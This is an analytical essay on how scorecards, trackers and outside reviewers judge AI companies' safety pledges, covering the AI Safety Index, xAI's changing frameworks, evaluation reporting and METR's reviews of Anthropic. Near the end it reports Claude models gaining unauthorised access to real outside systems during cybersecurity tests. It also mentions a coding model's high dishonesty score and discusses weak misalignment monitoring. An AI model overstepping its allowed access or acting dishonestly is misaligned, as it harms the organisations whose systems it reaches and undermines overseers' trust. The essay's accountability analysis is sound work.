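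A company could also earn a point for a constructive step even if its other conduct worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. The researchers note that Meta's end-to-end encryption also prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platform. They deliberately ignored such conflicts. The pledge to "protect children" is so vague that they saw no consistent way to weigh good conduct against bad, so they credited any company that met a minimum standard.

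OpenAI's point for advancing safety research shows how low that minimum could be. The stated reason is that OpenAI developed its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety policy rather than research. OpenAI has also published a good deal of safety research and probably deserved the point. But it disbanded its Superalignment team in the year under review, and the rules did not allow that to count against it. The rules also excluded Fortune's reporting on the team's missing computing power because it came from journalists.

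The scorers also sometimes accepted a policy as proof of practice. Anthropic got a point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that it has a programme to do so. It got another for protecting its weights because, in the researchers' words, it "is implementing" controls such as requiring two people to approve access. Meta got no point for writing that it intended to detect insider threats.

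The researchers were right to refuse credit for an intention. But the documents they cite for Anthropic show only a policy and some unfinished work, stages two and three of the six described earlier, while the point they awarded suggests that the measures were already in operation. They may well have been, but another company could have earned the same credit by changing "we will" to "we are".

The main limit of any scorecard that accepts only companies' own documents is that its scorers can't detect a claim that is complete, specific and false. They can detect a claim whose own wording falls short of the pledge, as they did with Salesforce's bug bounties. A company that overstates its work as complete earns a point, while one that admits the work is unfinished earns nothing.

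### Where companies get too little credit

The opposite error is most likely with measures that companies have good reason to keep quiet about, such as security. As the researchers acknowledge, a company may also have no right to reveal what it has shared with a government or a competitor. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with government, because of publicly known agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. If another company had briefed officials in confidence, a search of its website would not have revealed it.

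IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sell other businesses services that help detect insider threats. All three scored zero for insider-threat detection because none had stated that it applied such a service to its own AI. A company that sells this protection probably also uses it internally, although its programme might cover customer records and not model weights.

Some companies lost points because they described their work badly. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but did not explain which risks they covered, so it got no credit for them. IBM hired an outside company to attack its Granite model but got no point for external red-teaming, because it gave no details of how the testers worked. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got that point for taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM's testing may have come closer to the detailed programme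 covering every major release that companies had pledged, but the other companies' work was easier to see.

The researchers have a good answer to the argument from secrecy. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so it must be possible to disclose something without giving much away. A thief learns little from the sentence "we have an insider-threat programme", but the public also learns little from it about whether the programme works. A secretive company could therefore raise its score quite easily without giving outsiders much more reason to trust it.

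### How much silence proves

A company's silence about a safety measure is evidence that it lacks the measure only to the extent that it would have mentioned the measure if it had it. Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much the strength of this evidence varies between measures.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 companies have a certain security measure, and 60% of those say nothing about it. Of the 500 without it, 98% say nothing and 2% falsely claim to have it. Then 300 silent companies have the measure and 490 don't, so the chance that a silent company has it is 300 out of 790, or 38%. That is not much lower than the 50% chance for all the companies.

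Now suppose the measure is a bug bounty. A bounty attracts reports only if outsiders know about it, so perhaps 5% of companies with one say nothing. That leaves 25 silent companies with a bounty and 490 without, and the chance that a silent company has one falls to about 5%.

| Invented figures | Security measure | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company has it, before the search | 50% | 50% |
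| Chance of silence if the company has it | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of silence if it doesn't | 98% | 98% |
| Chance that the company has it, after silence | 38% | 5% |
| Chance that the company has it, after a published claim | 95% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues found low scores for both kinds of measure. Eight companies got zero on bug bounties, where the average was 34%, and at least ten got zero on weight security. The zeros on bounties are much stronger evidence that companies hadn't done the work. Still, 5% may be too low a figure for the chance that a company with a bounty programme says nothing about it, because some companies run bounties by invitation. Anthropic and Inflection got credit for closed programmes, but Cohere got none because it had published too little about its own for the scorers to judge.

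The starting probability also matters. For a company that sells insider-threat detection, a checker might reasonably start at 80% instead of 50%. With the same figures for security, silence would lower that only to 71%. Treating IBM's zero as a finding that IBM has no such programme would be a mistake.

The least certain number in the example is the share of companies without the security measure that claim to have it, which is set at 2%. Raising it to 10% lowers the chance that a company claiming the measure has it from 95% to 80%, but raises the chance for a silent company only from 38% to 40%. The points for published claims therefore depend far more on this unknown figure than the zeros for silence do, though critics of scorecards tend to complain about the zeros. A scorecard maker who takes companies at their word cannot estimate the figure.

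Scorers could make their results more useful by using three marks: one for evidence that the measure exists, one for evidence that it doesn't, and one for no evidence either way. They could also ask the company directly and in confidence. Suppose a company with an unpublished security measure would leave such a question unanswered only 30% of the time. If the company doesn't answer, the chance that it has the measure is 23%, well below the 38% after ordinary silence.

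### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, puts questions to companies. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing.

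The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, outside research and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine replied. Seven outside experts then read the evidence, and each gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged these grades within each area and then across the six areas.

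| Company | Score (an A is 4.0) | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area, so each expert decided which mattered most and could give little weight to a trivial disclosure. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, and readers can't trace a company's grade back to particular facts as they can with the 480 scores for the White House pledges. Small differences between grades also mean little. OpenAI's 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary between C and C+, is a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text.

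The experts could consider evidence that Wang and colleagues had excluded, including contrary conduct. They gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but lowered the company's governance grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. If they had looked only for a constructive step, the policy would have been enough to earn credit. They also took account of OpenAI's disclosure that outside testers had finished their work only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. Without that detail, the statement that outsiders tested the model would still have been true, but readers might have assumed that the testing came before internal use.

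Four of the indicators use benchmarks run by outside researchers, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, so a company can't improve these results by describing itself more favourably. The experts cautioned that a good result on these tests shows little more than "basic functionality".

For most of the other indicators, the institute depends on companies' honesty. It writes that it cannot independently verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also says it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. A broader range of sources therefore helps expose an overstated claim only if a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside researcher has already found something wrong. Outsiders are least likely to have found problems in the internal work they see least, such as security.

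The institute did not grade companies on weight security because they disclose so little about it. Wang and colleagues had scored such silence as zero. A zero can penalize a company for sensible secrecy, but leaving the subject out lets a company neglect one of its most important safeguards without affecting its grade. The omission is less likely to mislead readers about a particular company, provided they know the subject was left out.

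The experts had to interpret silence themselves when grading governance, and they disagreed. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. This is weak evidence of good conduct, because a company where staff have no safe way to complain would also produce few reports. All three companies got an F for governance.

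The four missing surveys are also hard to interpret. A company that ignores the whole survey leaves all 35 questions blank, perhaps because nobody had time or because its lawyers advised against replying. Its silence is some evidence of how willing it is to cooperate, which the institute grades as a separate indicator, but very little evidence about any one safety measure. A checker learns much more when a company answers 34 questions and skips only the one on whistleblowers.

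One objection to the grades is that experts worried about catastrophic AI risk could well be harsher than others, especially on existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F and none did better than a D+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against such risk, and several of the experts share its concerns. Axios names Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, all professors who work on AI.

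The published scores allow a rough test of how much the experts' outlook affected the grades. Leaving out existential safety raises Anthropic's average from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-. The top four companies stay in the same order, and Mistral still gets an F. The experts' outlook may have lowered the leaders' scores by part of a grade, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. This test can't rule out that the same experts were also too strict in the other five areas.

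Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes its model weights and argues that businesses using them can add whatever safety controls their situation requires. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do once it has given away its weights. But openness doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, or from answering a survey. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have also released open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

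### Scorecards with narrower questions

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, avoids much of the difficulty by rating companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a company plans to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it plans to assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute used these four headings and some of SaferAI's evidence in its own indicators on safety frameworks, but left the grading to its own experts.

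SaferAI bases its ratings mainly on the text of a company's safety framework, which anyone can read. If the framework has no threshold for halting development, the scorer can see the gap without guessing what the company does in private. But a company could score well with an excellent framework that it ignores.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, measures what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues, who based their method on it, say it has 100 indicators covering the data and computing power that go into a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. If a company has published nothing about its training data, the scorer can record that as a fact without estimating how likely the company was to keep quiet.

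A high score for transparency doesn't show that a company has carried out its safety measures. A company can lose points for saying nothing about a security programme that works well, and gain them for a detailed account of one that doesn't. Both scores would be correct as measures of openness, but a journalist or an official would be wrong to treat them as measures of safety.

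## How trackers check deadlines, progress reports and changed pledges

A checker needs a commitment tracker to tell whether a company kept a particular promise on time or rewrote it afterwards, because a grade from a single date can't show this. The tracker needs to include the promise's original wording, its due date, dated evidence of progress and a history of edits.

Even a week's gap can matter when trackers check a pledge. Google promises in its safety framework to run new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, the watchdog group that complained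 about OpenAI, asked for the new evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. Someone grading Google in March would have found a model card in place and had no reason to ask about the week before it was published.

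### The Seoul tracker and its relatives

The Seoul commitments had a deadline but no official body to check compliance. The Midas Project checks it through its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the sixteen original signatories. The project divides their pledge into components and gives each company a verdict of fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled, along with a letter grade.

The Midas Project (2025) announced its results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the pledge. This must mean that each missed at least one component rather than all of them, because Meta was among the ten and had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague.

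The tracker's verdicts on whether companies published what they promised are more reliable than its grades. If a company promised a document and none can be found, it almost certainly didn't keep the promise, and anyone can repeat the check by looking for the document. The grades depend on the tracker's opinion of how good each policy is and, where there is evidence, how well the company has carried it out. There was little such evidence so soon after the deadline, so the first grades mostly measured how well companies had written their policies.

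AI Lab Watch, a website that also graded companies, kept a broader list of their promises on extreme risks. In *AI companies' commitments*, the post that announced the list, the site's author asked readers to send in missing promises and urged companies to distinguish their plans from binding commitments. The author also intended to keep the list up to date but may not have done so, so readers should check when it was last edited before relying on it.

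Other trackers are more clearly active. The Midas Project records changed and broken policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, which has entries from 2026. METR compared the wording of companies' frameworks in August 2024 and published an updated comparison in December 2025. Software for Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has checked 56 policies from twelve AI providers twice a day since 11 November 2025, so nobody has to remember to look. These policies are mainly rules about how customers may use the products, so the collection complements a tracker of safety pledges but can't replace one.

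### When xAI met its pledge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments and so owed a safety framework by 10 February 2025. It produced a document with that date. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company limited the policy to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model that people were then using. For six tests of biological and cyber abilities it gave the threshold as "X%", followed by an example figure. It planned to release an updated version within three months.

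Three months later, on 10 May, xAI had not published a new version. The Midas Project noticed, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that xAI had missed its own deadline. The deadline was a little less firm than the headlines suggest, because xAI had written that it "planned" to publish, which is weaker than a promise. xAI had also reissued the draft with the date of 20 February and left "within three months" unchanged, so the deadline could generously be read as 20 May, which xAI also missed.

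In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Outsiders couldn't tell whether the draft framework applied to Grok 4, because they didn't know which models xAI had been developing in February.

The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August, 102 days after the May date. It no longer excluded existing models, and it set two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

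The date on which xAI met its Seoul pledge depends on what a checker thinks the pledge required.

| What the pledge required | When xAI met it |
|---|---|
| A published document about severe risks | 10 February 2025, on time |
| A framework that covers current models and has real thresholds | 20 August 2025, 191 days late |
| A framework that also explains what follows when a model crosses a threshold | Not by December 2025 |
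| Conduct that follows the framework | Disputed |

In December, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) credited xAI with setting quantitative thresholds but found no explanation of how a breach would lead to safeguards.

Counting the pledge as met on time is too generous. Signatories had agreed to set thresholds and to show how they had met the commitments, and a company can't do either with a placeholder like "X%". They had also agreed to explain how they would stay below their thresholds, so there is reason to ask for more than the August version contained. A fair tracker would mark the pledge as partly met in February and largely met in August, and give both dates. It would not accuse xAI of overstating completion in February. Although the company was late, it reported its progress accurately, marking every page of the document as a draft and admitting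 that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

The dispute about conduct began a week after the August version came out, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model carries out tasks by itself as an agent.

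xAI had not exempted coding models when it set the limit. However, elsewhere in the framework it had written that for some types of release the benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. With that exception, a tracker can record that xAI exceeded its limit but can't be sure that it broke its policy. The exception also makes the limit much less useful to outsiders, since they can't predict when xAI will apply it.

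### The AI Elections Accord

Most pledges have no due date, so trackers have to rely on companies' progress reports. The largest attempt to check such reports concerned the AI Elections Accord, which technology companies launched in Munich in February 2024. The 27 signatories made eight promises about deceptive AI content in elections, including promises to detect it, respond to it and teach the public about it. The Brennan Center warned that year that the accord had no way to gauge companies' progress, and then tried to gauge it itself.

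The Brennan Center used three sets of reports from companies that had signed the AI elections accord. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024, the accord's website invited updates for September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85% of companies had given Warner some information, but fewer than half had responded to each of the other two requests. Companies that did respond often skipped some of their promises. Even in their letters to Warner, which could cover anything, they addressed only 75% of their promises on average.

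The researchers rated each report on each promise as met, partially met or not met. They did not try to verify companies' claims, so they could not confirm that any promise had been kept. A rating of "met" meant that a company had described enough specific actions. Google's letter to Warner earned this rating for public education because it mentioned information panels and €25 million in funding. For the same promise and the same work, Google's update on the accord's website earned only "partially met" because it said that Google supported media literacy efforts but gave no specific actions.

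The "not met" ratings are even easier to misread, because none of them rests on evidence that a company failed to act. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of them went to companies that had submitted no report, and the other 34.5% went to companies whose report didn't mention the promise in question.

In its company-by-company table, the Brennan Center (2025) rated Adobe's promise on technology as met in two reports, because Adobe attaches "content credentials", a record of where an image came from, to pictures made with its Firefly generator. The promise's third rating was "not met" because Adobe didn't answer the December request. The researchers used each company's best rating of the three, which was sensible but meant that one detailed letter was enough for a good result.

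The lack of common metrics was a bigger problem than the missing letters. The accord introduced many of its actions with phrases such as "this might include", so the researchers had to set their own threshold, and they counted a promise as met if a company had done most of the examples. Companies could also choose what to report. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, for instance, a maker of voice-cloning tools wrote, "We continuously monitor for and remove content that violates this policy". That would be true whether the company had removed ten fake recordings or ten thousand, even if it had missed most of the fakes on its service.

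If the signatories had agreed to report how many deceptive items they found, how many they removed, and how long each stayed online, readers could at least have compared the companies. But companies could still have miscounted, so the Brennan Center also recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors.

### Pledges that companies rewrite

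The most important pledges that companies have rewritten before anyone could test them are those to pause development. According to Axios, the experts who graded companies for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The experts called this "moving the goalposts". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the companies had originally committed to pause unilaterally, and that under some of the newer policies a company's response depends on what its competitors do.

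Anthropic's changed pledge is the best documented. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment, according to Gallagher.

Anthropic staff gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

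Google had given a reason similar to Kaplan's a year earlier, in its February 2025 framework. It argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Karnofsky's argument matters for honest reporting. If finding a model dangerous would stop the company's work, everyone involved has a motive to find it safe. Dropping the pause removes much of that motive, so Anthropic's reports on its models may become more accurate. But the public has lost the protection the pause was supposed to provide and still depends on Anthropic's own account of the risks. Outside testing would have reduced the same pressure without giving up the pause, though it would not have addressed Kaplan's worry about competitors.

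xAI was not one of the four companies, but its successive frameworks show how much a pledge's wording can change in sixteen months. The last column of the table comes from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | Below "X%", with 50% as an example | "less than 1 out of 2" | No figure |
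| Role of the limits in releasing a model | Safeguards "adequate only if" the model is within them | xAI will "balance various factors" | xAI proceeds only if it finds the risks "acceptable" |
| Security against thieves not working for a state | xAI "intend[s] to implement" sufficient measures | xAI "has implemented" sufficient measures | xAI "has implemented appropriate" measures |

The August version has real numbers, which make it look stricter than the draft, but xAI had removed the sentence that made those numbers decisive. The limits on restricted biology and chemistry questions and on dishonesty were both still in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, but were gone by the following June.

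The 2026 version is stronger in some respects. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. It also applies its test of acceptable risk to developing a model as well as releasing it, which is closer to the Seoul text. But only xAI can judge whether a risk is "acceptable", whereas anyone with access to the model and to MASK could have checked whether the model met the MASK limit.

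The security row shows that between February and August 2025, xAI went from saying it intended to build defences that could stop a motivated thief to saying it had built them. This status claim is about results, the last of the six stages described earlier, and xAI published no evidence for it in the August framework. In December it added details, including encryption of the model weights and real-time monitoring. By June 2026 it had dropped the word "sufficient" and cited a recognised security standard and outside evaluations of its controls. The later claim is more modest and better supported. The August claim may have been true, but a reader who saw only the latest version wouldn't know that xAI had made it.

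### Why trackers need the old text

A tracker that keeps only a company's current policy will miss most of this. Suppose someone checked in July 2026 whether Grok Code Fast 1 had been within xAI's limits. The framework in force at that time had no numerical limit on dishonesty, so a score of 71.9% would not have exceeded anything. The checker would have found no problem without a saved copy of the August 2025 version. A pause commitment can disappear in the same way, and a company that has deleted one will appear never to have broken it.

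Small edits are the hardest to notice. When xAI reissued its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) on 20 February 2025, it added an exception that let its models answer dangerous requests if the information was "readily and easily available" elsewhere. xAI did not note the change in the document, which it still called the "first draft iteration", so a reader could discover the exception only by comparing the two files. The exception may well be reasonable, since refusing to repeat what anyone can find in a search doesn't protect anyone.

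Other changes happen over years. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A reader with a series of dated copies of the companies' policies can find when each ban ended.

### When a revision is legitimate

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a pledge. In its February 2025 draft, xAI suggested a limit of 15% on a virology test, though the best models already scored 35.4%. In August it instead limited how often a model would answer restricted questions. That is probably a better measure of safeguards, because a model can know a lot of virology and still refuse to help someone make a weapon. If a tracker counted every such change as a broken promise, companies would keep bad tests or promise less.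 A company that makes ten serious pledges and breaks two may also deserve more trust than one that makes none.

The Seoul text gives trackers a partial test for changed pledges. Signatories' approaches "may evolve" because the science is still developing, but companies must publicly explain the change and their reasons, according to AGORA. Trackers should also consider timing, because a company that relaxes a limit long before any of its models comes near it is in a better position than one that does so the week before a launch. Companies should also keep the old version of a pledge available and specify which version they mean when they report compliance.

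Anthropic met the openness requirement, since it published its change as a numbered version and senior staff explained it. Its reasons fit the Seoul text less well, because it cited pressure from competitors, which is not a scientific development. xAI was less open, because it did not explain in its 2026 framework why it had dropped its two limits. The framework often uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI, which suggests that xAI rewrote the policy partly to suit European rules.

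Both companies also signed the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and neither can edit that text. A tracker should therefore list a company's own policy and the Seoul pledge separately. It also needs a "withdrawn" verdict in addition to fulfilled, partial and unfulfilled. It should list Anthropic's promise to pause as "withdrawn, February 2026", with the old wording and the company's reasons.

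## What outside reviewers find in test reports and company records

A tracker can record that a company published a test report on time, but judging what the tests prove takes someone who understands them. A company can finish testing a model for dangerous abilities and report the work accurately, yet have no good grounds for concluding that the model is safe. That conclusion also requires results that would have been different if the model had been dangerous, and an explanation of where the company sets the threshold for danger.

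### What published test reports leave out

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. In its April 2025 report on o3, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help making known biological weapons, which implied that they couldn't yet do so. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. OpenAI did not explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or what scores would have led it to the opposite one.

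The scores don't prove that o3 was dangerous. Answering written questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a beginner through it, and OpenAI may have had that in mind. One commenter on the post defended very high thresholds because current tests don't require long memory or continuous learning, and so are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. That may be right, but such tests also can't rule out danger.

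Companies can also underestimate a model by testing it badly. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to do its best, for instance by giving it the right tools and several attempts. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

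Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Stein-Perlman also concedes that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its tests didn't support it.

### The STREAM comparison

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is more systematic. It compares three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, depending for example on whether people or a model grade the answers.

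Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests separately, and all three settled disagreements together. Before finalising their judgements, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Reporting on individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

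None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or concrete results that would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for checking a safety claim, because it lets a company look at any score and decide afterwards that it was low enough. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine into an overall judgement. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may need to weigh evidence as a whole, and ask only that they publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk.

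Small omissions can change what readers conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When outside reviewers added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test the experts had faced a harder version, which somewhat favours the model in the comparison. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, but it had used an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Someone who relied on OpenAI's figures would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

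The comparison covers three reports that are now well over a year old, and reporting seems to the researchers to have become more detailed over time. Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, STREAM measures only disclosure, but it sensibly allows that a company can earn credit for details withheld for security reasons if a third party has seen them and vouches for them. Readers then need to know who the third party is and what it saw.

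### What reports leave out about the evaluators

Evaluators seldom report in detail what access they had, how they were chosen or who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 by AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators. Each report was scored from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered nine subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the company chose its evaluators and who paid them.

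Only 3 of the 20 reports gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people hired to provide human baselines. Seven specified what access or resources the evaluators had. None stated when its findings would go out of date, for instance after further training of the model. A reader could usually find out what the evaluators had tested, but not how long they had spent on it or whether the company could stop them from publishing.

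Staufer and colleagues also scored disclosure, not the quality of the work. All three METR reports in the sample scored zero on integrity. METR's more recent reviews disclose much more. They open by stating what the reviewers saw and what rights the company had over the text, which readers need to know to interpret the reviews.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the public one is misleading, which readers with only the public version cannot do.

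In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined one part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

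Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight numbered claims. Some are about the models' abilities, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret. Others are about the models' aims or the chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

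METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

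This last finding comes closest to overstated completion, because readers of only the published version would probably have placed the monitoring at a later stage than METR did. It doesn't show that Anthropic made a false statement about its monitoring, since a company can describe a system accurately and leave out the cases where it failed.

### How a reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the reasons

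METR could agree with Anthropic's rating while disagreeing with much of its argument, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, that would try to, and that safeguards fail to stop. The overall risk is the three probabilities multiplied together, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. Suppose also that everyone calls a risk of 1% or less "low".

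| Invented figures | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| It would try, if capable | 5% | 30% |
| Safeguards would fail to stop it | 20% | 60% |
| Overall risk today | 0.1% | 0.36% |
| Overall risk once a model is certainly capable | 1% | 18% |

Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, both call today's risk low, but METR bases that judgment almost entirely on the model's limited ability, which will not last as models improve. If a model were certainly capable, Anthropic would still call the risk low, while METR would put it at almost one in five. A headline saying that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would leave out their main disagreement.

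METR had already disagreed earlier in the year with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and development, meaning the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded it to accept the conclusion.

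A reviewer who only agrees or disagrees with a company's conclusion leaves out what the company most needs to fix. Separate verdicts on the conclusion and the evidence for it would be more useful, and would make it harder for the company to quote a favourable result as an endorsement of its safeguards.

### What turned up in Anthropic's own records

Preparing for a review can expose errors before the reviewer reads anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

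In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff noticed a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious.

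Anthropic had no apparent reason to hide one incident after admitting to three, so this looks like an honest mistake, but it left readers of the July announcement with the wrong count for over a month. The mistake was discovered because someone outside the company had asked for the records. If they had instead asked for a signed statement that the search was complete, Anthropic might well have given them one.

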